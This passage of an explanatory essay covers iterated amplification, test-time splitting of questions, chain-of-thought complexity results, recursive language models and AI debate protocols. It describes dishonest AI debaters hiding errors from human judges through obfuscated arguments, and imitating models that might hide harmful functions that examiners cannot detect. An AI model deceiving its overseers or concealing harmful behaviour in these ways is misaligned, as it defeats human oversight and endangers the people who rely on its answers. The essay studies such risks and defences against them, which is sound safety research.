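The ceiling applies to a single call to the distilled model. Christiano's 2018 design breaks questions down only during training, but developers could keep doing so afterward and use the amplified system itself. AlphaGo Zero similarly used search during its matches, which made it about 2,130 Elo points stronger than it was without search. Evans and colleagues proposed this approach for amplification in 2019 as the third of their research projects, but ran no experiments.

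Iterated amplification produces two ways of answering a question. The fast one is a single call to the distilled model, which may be wrong. The slow one splits the question into subquestions and calls the same network up to n times. The simplest proposed system always runs the fast procedure, then decides whether to run the slow one as well. The task sets a penalty for time and computation, which the system must weigh against the greater accuracy of the slow answer. A more elaborate system could also choose which subquestions to split first and how far to go. AlphaZero used a much cruder rule, spending a fixed share of its remaining time on each move regardless of the position.

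The same choice can help during training. If the network already answers one kind of question perfectly, developers can skip amplification for those questions. Where it is unreliable, falling back on the slow procedure keeps some of the network's errors out of the next round's training answers.

### When to fall back

Evans and colleagues suggest two ways to make the decision. Developers can run both procedures on every training question and train the system to recognise when the slow one is worth the extra time. Or they can rely on the network's confidence in its fast answer. This requires a calibrated network, one that is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%.

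For example, suppose that the slow procedure takes 100 calls and is right 95% of the time, and that a correct answer is worth 1,000 calls. If the network's confidence is c, running the slow procedure pays when

(0.95 − c) × 1,000 > 100

The system should therefore fall back whenever c is below 85%. Now suppose 80% of questions are easy, and the network gets 99% of the easy questions right and 40% of the hard ones.

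| Rule | Calls per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the fast answer | 1 | 87.2% |
| Always run the slow procedure | 100 | 95.0% |
| Fall back on every hard question | 21 | 98.2% |
| Fall back on half of the hard questions | 11 | 92.7% |

Here a calibrated network does better than always running the slow procedure, because splitting an easy question only adds chances to go wrong. In the last row, the network is wrongly confident about half of the hard questions.

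Overconfidence is a realistic worry. Evans and colleagues cite a study that found image-recognition networks poorly calibrated by default. Rescaling the networks' raw scores by a single fitted number worked well as a correction. But fitting that number requires questions with known answers, and nobody has the answers to the hardest questions in iterated amplification. Developers could fit it to the slow procedure's answers instead, but the model's confidence would then measure agreement with the slow procedure, and mistakes shared by both would go unnoticed.

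*Machine Learning Projects on IDA* (2019), a short summary of the proposal, adds that the extra computation should go to questions that are hard but solvable. Low confidence alone doesn't identify these, since the network may have equally low confidence on a question that no amount of splitting would solve.

### Checkpoints in the row of boxes

Suppose the network in the hundred-box example, which has room for ten codes, stores codes 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. To answer question 59, the system queries the network for code 59, then 58, and so on down to code 50, which the network supplies. A chain of nine people then opens boxes 51 to 59, one each.

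No question takes more than nine such steps, and the average is 4.5. Ten stored answers therefore cover all hundred questions, although a single call can still answer only ten. If the network stored codes 1 to 10 instead, question 100 would take 90 steps. With evenly spaced codes, doubling the storage roughly halves the longest chain. With ten evenly spaced codes for a row of 10,000 boxes, a question would take up to 999 steps.

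Ordinary distillation gives the same credit for any ten codes, so it wouldn't reliably find these checkpoints. Developers would have to train only on every tenth question and let people open ten boxes per round instead of one. The network would then learn code 10 in the first round, code 20 in the second, and all ten checkpoint codes by the tenth.

### What written steps add

Written reasoning is another way to make many calls to one network. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the power this adds depends on how the number of written steps grows with n, the length of the question.

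| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, which include lists of shuffles |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A model can track a list of shuffles by writing down the arrangement after each one, so it needs no more layers for a million shuffles than for ten.

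To reach all of P, the proof simulates a Turing machine and writes one token for each of the machine's steps. A token records what the machine wrote and how its head moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out which symbol is under the head. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe how it does this:

1. Add up all the head's movements so far to find its current cell.
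2. Find the most recent step at which the head was on that cell.
3. Read off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

This takes the same number of layers after a million steps as after ten.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, so polynomially many steps are enough for every problem in P/poly. This class goes beyond P, and the result covers it because they allow a different network for each input length. Written steps can make up for a lack of layers, but the network still has to store a description of the circuit. In their construction, the parameters include a list of numbers for every position in the text, so storage grows with the number of steps.

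They also trained small transformers on shuffles, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. Networks that wrote out their steps needed only a few layers, while the others needed far more or failed altogether.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that written steps reach all of P uses a slightly idealised transformer:

- Attention divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest.
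- Each position can look at earlier positions but not at itself.
- The network can rescale a selected part of its numbers before each layer, whereas standard designs rescale all of them together.
- The number of bits per number grows with the logarithm of the total length of the text.

The proof that polynomially many steps aren't enough to solve problems outside P relies only on the assumption about bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if the number of written steps is unlimited.

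Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether P is larger than TC⁰ as an open question in August 2026. Li and colleagues avoid this question by using a fixed number of bits for each number, as real hardware does. A single call then can't solve anything outside AC⁰, a class like TC⁰ but without gates that count their inputs. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't determine whether most of their input bits are ones, which a transformer with written steps can do easily. Written steps therefore provably add power to networks of fixed precision.

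These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that running a large transformer polynomially many times will often be impractical. Polynomially many calls to a polynomial-size network stay within P/poly, so writing out steps can't bring the system up to strong HCH.

### Fresh contexts for subquestions

A model that writes everything into one text can only reason until that text fills its context, the amount of text it can read at once. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) analyse a model that can call itself. Each call starts a new context containing only the subquestion, and only the answer goes back to the caller. This is weak HCH with a network in place of the person.

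If each context may grow polynomially with the question, a model that never calls itself can solve only problems in P. With a fixed number of nested levels, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, and with unlimited nesting, every problem in EXP. In the proof for EXP, each context holds the original question and the indices of a time step and a tape cell, much like the messages in the proof for weak HCH.

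The running time grows long even though the contexts stay short. The nesting may have to be exponentially deep, and the model may answer the same subquestion repeatedly unless the system saves the answers. Saving them can greatly reduce the running time when most subquestions repeat, as on the map with 64 towns.

### What a million calls buy

Suppose each question splits into ten different subquestions, and people can make at most a million calls to the network. Six levels of splitting produce a million subquestions, so splitting adds six levels to whatever the network can do in a single call. If the original question needs forty levels, each of those million calls has to answer a question that needs another 34.

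Raising the budget from a million calls to a billion adds only three more levels. In a chain, where each question leads to just one other, a million calls would extend the system's reach by a million steps, so the shape of the tree matters as much here as it did for the growth of the network. If every branch needs new work, handling six extra levels in a single call would require a network a million times larger. Splitting questions at test time therefore helps considerably when the network falls just short.

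The budget can stretch much further if the network answers some share of the subquestions correctly at every level and identifies the ones it can't answer, because only those need to be split further.

| Share answered directly | Expected calls for forty levels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10⁴⁰ |
| 80% | 11 trillion |
| 85% | 220 million |
| 90% | 400 |

If the network can answer 90% of subquestions directly, each split leaves on average one that needs another split, so the tree stops widening. At 80%, each split leaves two, and the number of questions to split doubles at every level. A modest improvement in the network can therefore turn an impossible search into one that takes little compute. The network must answer most questions at every level, including the hardest ones near the top, but it doesn't need to answer every question 34 levels up.

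### Expense, delay and errors

Training uses compute once, while splitting questions uses more with every answer. Ord gives rough figures for a large language model that trains on 10 trillion tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. Running it takes more compute than training it only after about 10 billion answers. If each answer took a million calls of that length, this would happen after 10,000 answers. The extra compute may be well worth it for a single important question, and unlike with a larger network, people can use it only on the questions that need it.

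Ord also gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much computation per answer improves performance about as much as using five times as much for training. By this rule, a million-fold increase per answer would match a 16,000-fold increase in training. But he warned in February 2025 that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help. Developers were already finding ways to use more computation before reaching a plateau. OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

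Delay depends on how many calls can run at the same time. With enough computers, a six-level tree takes little longer than six rounds of splitting questions and six of combining answers, but a chain of a million steps has to run one step at a time.

Errors also limit the tree. By the same reasoning as in the error recursion, if an answer depends on a million replies, each reply can be wrong at most about once in ten million times if we want to guarantee that the answer is right 90% of the time. Voting helps only with errors the copies don't share.

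### Language models that call themselves

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that lets existing models split questions at test time. The system stores the question and any accompanying documents in a variable in a programming environment. The model sees only a short description of this variable, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code to inspect parts of the text, call a language model on them and store the results. The variable works like a pointer in strong HCH, because the model can pass on text it has never read.

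Two of their tests come from a benchmark called OOLONG. The questions in one depend on almost every line of a long list, and those in the other depend on almost every pair of entries. They tried GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering its subquestions, and an open model called Qwen3-Coder. The table shows scores out of 100.

| Set-up | GPT-5, lines | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, lines | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
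|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no calls to a model | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| One level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5's score rose from 0.1 to 76.0, but more than half of that gain came from the ability to write code, and the calls account for the other 32 points. The test with pairs also has only 20 questions. The average cost per question rose from $0.16 for the model alone to $0.39 with three levels. Elsewhere, costs varied widely because a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer.

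For Qwen3-Coder, more levels made both scores worse. Zhang and colleagues found that it often wrote faulty code, and that deeper nesting spread this problem to the calls below. But on questions that required searching through 1,000 documents, the model's score rose from 44.7 with one level to 68.7 with three.

How the model split the problems also mattered. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% with one level of calls, but its score on the maths problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, it solved 32.0% of the maths problems and 65.6% overall. Iterated amplification depends on splitting questions well, which this model often failed to do without hints.

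### A second level that made things worse

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of this work with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The simpler task was to find one phrase hidden in a long text.

| Model and task | Alone | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, hidden phrase | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| Kimi, hidden phrase | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, lines | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
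| Kimi, lines | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

DeepSeek alone took 3.6 seconds to find the phrase, compared with 89.3 seconds with one level and 344.5 seconds with two. In one of the two-level runs, it was asked for the "magic numbers" in the passage but instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

Each entry comes from a single run of 20 questions, so DeepSeek's drop from 42.1% to 33.7% amounts to about two questions. Its 0% score when answering alone is also misleading, because Wang found that it had worked out the answers but hadn't given them in the required format. The losses on the easy task are more convincing, and they support splitting questions only when the network can't manage alone.

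### Training a model to split

Neither of these projects trained the large models to work this way, and training seems to help. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting questions. Its scores on four unrelated tests rose by a median of 28%, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which it must decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The model fixes one value, calls itself on the simplified puzzle, and tries the opposite value if that fails. It was right on 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. It had seen no hard puzzles in training. A 235-billion-parameter model without this training scored 88%, 65% and 51%.

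They also trained a small network to work out who wins from a given position in 4 × 4 Go. With nested calls, it reproduced the full search correctly for 91.8% of ordinary positions, compared with 73.4% when it wrote everything into one text. For positions that required longer searches than any in training, the figures were 38.5% and 1.0%. The gap in final answers was much smaller, with both versions naming the right winner for more than 96% of ordinary positions. When the written search also had to be a valid proof, the nested version still scored 96.9%, but the single-text version fell to 81.6%.

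Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, explain why separate contexts help with longer problems. A model that sees the whole text can learn shortcuts. For example, if the answer to an inner subquestion always equals the final answer in training, the model can learn to copy it. This shortcut works on problems like those in training but fails on longer ones. A model that sees only the current subquestion can't learn it. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a model can perform perfectly on complete texts like those in training and still fail when asked one of the subquestions by itself. This matters for an amplified system because it asks each subquestion by itself.

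### Lessons kept as text

Splitting can also waste effort, because the system may work out the same method again for every question. One remedy is to distill the method into the network's parameters. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) tried another that leaves the parameters unchanged. They gave a coding agent the records of 35 to 50 earlier tasks and had it write 40 to 130 lines of practical rules, which they added to the instructions of a model with its reasoning mode turned off. One rule was that a customer-service model should not look up an account by email before the customer had given an email address. Writing a set of rules cost between $1.28 and $2.44.

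The table shows the share of new tasks that GPT-5.4-mini completed.

| Task | No reasoning | No reasoning, with rules | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 56.7% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Spreadsheets | 44.7% | 56.0% | 61.3% |
| Telephone-company support | 19.2% | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Shop support | 32.5% | 40.8% | 35.0% |

With the rules, the model wrote 2.9 to 4.5 times fewer tokens than in reasoning mode. The tests had only 40 or 50 tasks each, run three times, and the agent wrote each set of rules only once, so another attempt might have turned out differently. The rules also came from another model, Claude Sonnet 5, so the model didn't improve through its own work alone. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, did slightly worse at shop support with rules than without.

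Text of this kind can help when a network has too little storage. With a written list of all hundred codes, the network with room for ten could answer every question about the boxes. Such text is less useful when each question needs its own long series of steps, which is how Singh and colleagues explain the remaining gap on spreadsheets and telephone-company support. A support task may depend on which line a customer has, which plan is active and which setting the customer has just changed. No fixed set of rules contains that combination, so the model still has to work through it each time.

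## Does it matter if the result is weaker than HCH?

Falling short of HCH matters little for usefulness, because every other network of the same size also falls short. It matters more whether amplification uses the network as well as other training methods do, and it may not. The shortfall is more important for safety. The simplest reason to trust the trained system is that it answers as HCH would, so trusting a network that can't match HCH requires another reason. Research on AI debate has produced guarantees that assume only feasible amounts of computation, but nobody has shown that training produces the behaviour these guarantees require.

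### Best in class as the standard

Christiano's ideal in 2016 was for amplification to be able to reach every policy in the class that developers can run. By that standard, a ten-layer network succeeds if it becomes as good as a ten-layer network can be, and the network with room for ten codes succeeds if it stores the ten codes that people need most.

Christiano also doubted that people need unlimited power. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he agreed that amplification can't do better than a human thinking for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he expected humans to reach good enough answers eventually.

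Whether a result weaker than HCH is good enough depends on the systems it must compete with. Readers of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* noted that Christiano's stated goal was to compete with machine learning that ignores alignment. He thought developers could add very little overhead and still compete. Yudkowsky asked for a slowdown closer to 20-fold than to a million-fold, and Christiano replied that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". On the 2018 puzzles, amplification only doubled the computation per question, but there a short program split the questions using almost no computation.

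### Rivals of the same size

If a competitor trains an identical network by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying answers to imitate, the limits on a single call still apply because they hold for every setting of the parameters. Both teams therefore face the same ceiling if they score their networks on the same questions.

The two networks may still end up at different distances below it. Training rewards an imitator for matching the amplified system's answers, including details that don't make them better, such as a person's phrasing or habitual mistakes. Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation is generally harder than superior performance. It is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator, but they can't imitate one without pencil and paper.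 A network without spare capacity can learn the unhelpful details only in place of something else.

Learning by imitating search may have made the chess network weaker, since it solved more checkmates once researchers rewarded it for good results. But in chess, the reward comes from the rules. For a city's transit system, the competitor would have to reward a proxy for good transit, and could get a network that is better at the proxy but worse at transit.

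A rival may also find shortcuts that no decomposition leads to. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from learning facts about the world that people haven't learned. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The general problem is intractable in the worst case, so they think AlphaFold has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

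If nobody can put such regularities into words, people could keep splitting the question without finding them. The rival would then beat HCH on this task, and a larger network wouldn't help amplification catch up. This would be an obstruction in Christiano's sense, because the class contains a better policy that amplification can't reach. People in the tree could use AlphaFold as a tool, but they would have to trust predictions they couldn't derive themselves.

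Safety requirements could widen the gap further. One reader of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* expected developers who use only training methods they can trust to lose to developers who use any method. The reader guessed that building a general AI safely by amplification had a 5% chance of taking OpenAI at most twice as long as building one as fast as possible, a 30% chance of taking at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance of taking at most a hundred times as long. These guesses assume that distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever it takes to make that safe. Christiano was more hopeful in 2017, when he put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train safe, state-of-the-art agents at perhaps as high as 50%.

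### Safety arguments that describe the optimum

Hubinger's complexity results in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explicitly assume that the model is optimal. A person trusts the model's answer because she knows the model is optimal, and she may have no way to check the answer herself. Without optimal play, he notes, debate between AI systems covers only the problems whose answers a polynomial-time human can verify.

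A network of fixed size can't meet this condition once questions are hard enough. The reader who doubted that any physical machine could implement the equilibrium concluded that existing safety arguments wouldn't establish the safety of the systems people build. Another reader replied that it still helps to know what would happen at the optimum, and had more trust in reinforcement-learning algorithms that provably converge to the best policy given unlimited capacity, computation and data. A further reply agreed that arguments about the equilibrium don't automatically carry over to real models, but said this wasn't necessarily bad news for amplification. It means developers need guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium.

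Such guarantees have to cover more than accuracy. Suppose two networks each store ten of the hundred codes. One replies "I don't know" to the remaining ninety questions, and the other makes up a code each time. Both differ from HCH on ninety questions, so the measure D rates them equally. But if a wrong code sets off an explosive in the box, only the second network is dangerous. A network's capacity limits how many questions it can answer correctly, but doesn't determine what it does on the rest.

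### How quickly good behaviour degrades

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky asked how fast alignment is lost as imitation becomes less exact. Exact imitation appealed to him because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. Other training methods reward whatever people can test. For example, developers can easily test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but they would find it much harder to rule out that the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals.

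His answer depended on how the copy differs from the original:

- If it behaves exactly like Christiano but is five IQ points less intelligent, it will very probably not produce programs with hidden functions.
- If its outputs are only numerically close to his, the guarantee disappears quickly, because a clever adversary can do harm with small changes.
- If it only has to pass for human, nothing rules out harm that a human examiner can't detect.

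Ordinary distillation trains a model to produce outputs numerically close to those of the system it imitates, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining errors resemble those of a slightly less intelligent person. Each new round also imitates a system built from earlier imitations, so Yudkowsky wanted evidence that good intentions would be preserved from round to round.

Christiano agreed that nobody can rely on perfect imitation, and said his approach didn't. He expected imperfect imitations to make mistakes "all over the place", but wanted to train them so that being much less capable didn't make them dangerous. He proposed having a smarter overseer check the model's actions for harmful side effects, with some insight into its reasoning, for example by sharing parameters with it. He also proposed looking for situations where the model was especially likely to behave badly, or for proofs that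 it wouldn't. He considered both hard to do, and said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely consider his approach doomed.

One advantage of a fixed-size network is that the amplified system can serve as its overseer. The amplified system makes many calls to the network, so it can remain stronger than a single call even after the network stops improving. But it will share the network's blind spots. For example, a vote among identical copies can't supply a code that none of them has.

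### Debates that an honest AI can afford to win

Another response is to prove guarantees for AI systems with limited computation from the outset. Much of this work concerns debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a human judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. With optimal play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, but the honest side may need exponential computation to win.

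Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this requirement for a narrower set of problems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Suppose that someone could answer a question by following written instructions for T steps, some of which call for human judgement. Their simplest protocol works like this:

1. The first AI writes out all T steps.
2. The second AI points to a step that it considers wrong.
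3. The judge checks only that step.

If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and the second AI can find it by going through them all. No objection succeeds if every step is right. The honest side needs computation proportional to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however many steps the argument has.

People don't always agree, so a second protocol uses probabilities. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. If the first AI excludes a study as flawed, it must also predict how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If the second AI objects, human raters judge that study, and the first AI wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

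Small errors in these predictions could add up over many steps. The theorem therefore assumes that if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K·δ, for some constant K. The number of judgements grows with K² but not with T. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement.

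Both protocols require an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, objects that this excludes many efficient strategies, because they have no checkable written justification of manageable length. These would include any shortcuts a rival uses that can't be put into words. He also objects that the human judge has to be correct and unbiased. The AI systems also have to predict human judgements very accurately.

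These results don't increase what the network can compute in a single call. The network may be able to produce an argument of T steps, but it has to write it out over many calls. The method therefore suits systems that continue to reason in writing after training. Once deployed, the two AI systems still debate, but without a human judge, and people trust the first system's answer if the second finds no flaw in it.

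### When neither side can find the flaw

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, but if debaters may instead split a claim and examine only one part, a dishonest one can hide an error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two huge primes. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that x isn't prime, but finding its factors could take far more computation than either has. The honest debater therefore knows that the argument contains a false claim but can't say which one. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person can't combine subanswers correctly if nobody can tell which are wrong.

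In prover-estimator debate, the honest side doesn't have to find the error. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last round.

Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gains

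0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying that 90% is too high also gains her nothing on average, so Bob can hold his own without factoring x.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from profiting from wrong answers and needs only moderately more computation than hers. If Alice splits each claim into q subclaims, Bob's computation includes a factor of q·2^(3q). This factor is 128 for two subclaims but about 11 billion for ten, so the method is feasible only if each split produces few subclaims.

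An honest Alice also needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ·ε probability of being wrong whenever each subanswer has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If her conclusion instead requires each of 99 subclaims to be true, ρ is 99.

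The same property would slow the growth of errors in amplification. If people combined the answers in a ρ-stable way, each round would multiply the error rate by at most ρ, however many subquestions they asked.

If Alice can answer all her subclaims and her arguments are stable, the theorem implies that at equilibrium she answers nearly all questions correctly. Without a stable argument, she may lose even when she is right, but an honest Bob can still beat her when she is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety. Christiano similarly wanted imperfect imitation to make a less capable system less helpful but not more dangerous.

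The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a wrong answer to a particular one. It also describes an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob finds his best reply. Unlike the equilibrium of HCH, this one requires only bounded players, so real networks could in principle reach it. But the proof constructs Bob step by step using the true answers, which can take exponential computation to obtain, so it doesn't provide a practical way to find him. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, the UK's AI Security Institute suspects that this computation is unavoidable. The institute also calls systematic human error a major problem for debate.

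### A stronger guarantee in 2026

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the original proof of the main theorem and repaired the theorem by redefining stability. The corrected version appeared in July 2026. Where the old definition used conditional probabilities, the new one limits only each subclaim's own probability of being wrong, so errors in different subclaims can be correlated in any way.

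In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then checks how sensitive her conclusion is to errors. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there.

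Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support her, and names 66 of them. If fewer than 50 of the 99 do, at least 17 of the 66 don't, so checking one at random has more than a 1-in-4 chance of finding a false example. If she names only 50, a single false example could change the result, and Bob might have only a 1-in-50 chance of finding it. The protocol can reject that argument as too sensitive to a single error.

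If the argument has d levels of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough for Bob to catch it 99% of the time. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking the full tree would take about 9.5 billion human judgements. But running thousands of debates for every question would still be a far greater slowdown than the tenfold one that Christiano thought a project couldn't survive.

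This guarantee holds for every individual question and against any strategy Alice might use, so the protection against false claims doesn't require her to have reached an optimum. Bob needs to know only how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false. If Alice's network is too small or badly trained, she may lose debates she should win, but Bob still has the same chance of catching her errors. Commenters on Hubinger's post called for guarantees of this kind. This one still requires correct human judgements at the bottom of the tree and a method of combining subanswers that everyone accepts as valid.

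Li and colleagues also proved that, in general, no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and can't analyse how people reach them. On a tree where every level has sensitivity ρ and all the bottom questions are different, the number of judgements needed for reliable checking grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ. Very sensitive arguments, such as long proofs in which every step matters, therefore still take many judgements to check this way.

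### Whether debate needs two AI systems, and whether they can learn it

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. They show that one AI is enough if the conclusion stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. The judge then needs to check only about 1/ε judgements, or about a hundred if ε is 1%. This method is secure against any dishonest AI limited to polynomial computation, which is a reasonable assumption about real networks. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation that relies on human judgement, because a single wrong judgement changes the result of the most fragile ones.

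Lechner and colleagues raise the more basic objection that most of this theory assumes the debaters already know how the judge will decide, whereas during training they have to learn it. Their proof shows that in some cases opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

A fallible judge makes learning much harder. For any m greater than one, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most m mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to m × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a supposedly correct label after each guess, the error rate can instead approach the rate of wrong labels.

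Lechner and colleagues constructed these worst cases for their proofs, so real training may go better. In the October protocol, Bob can follow a fixed procedure, so he has less to learn. Alice still has to learn to answer her subclaims correctly and to find arguments that aren't too sensitive. If she fails, the protocol may reject most of the useful things she could have told people.
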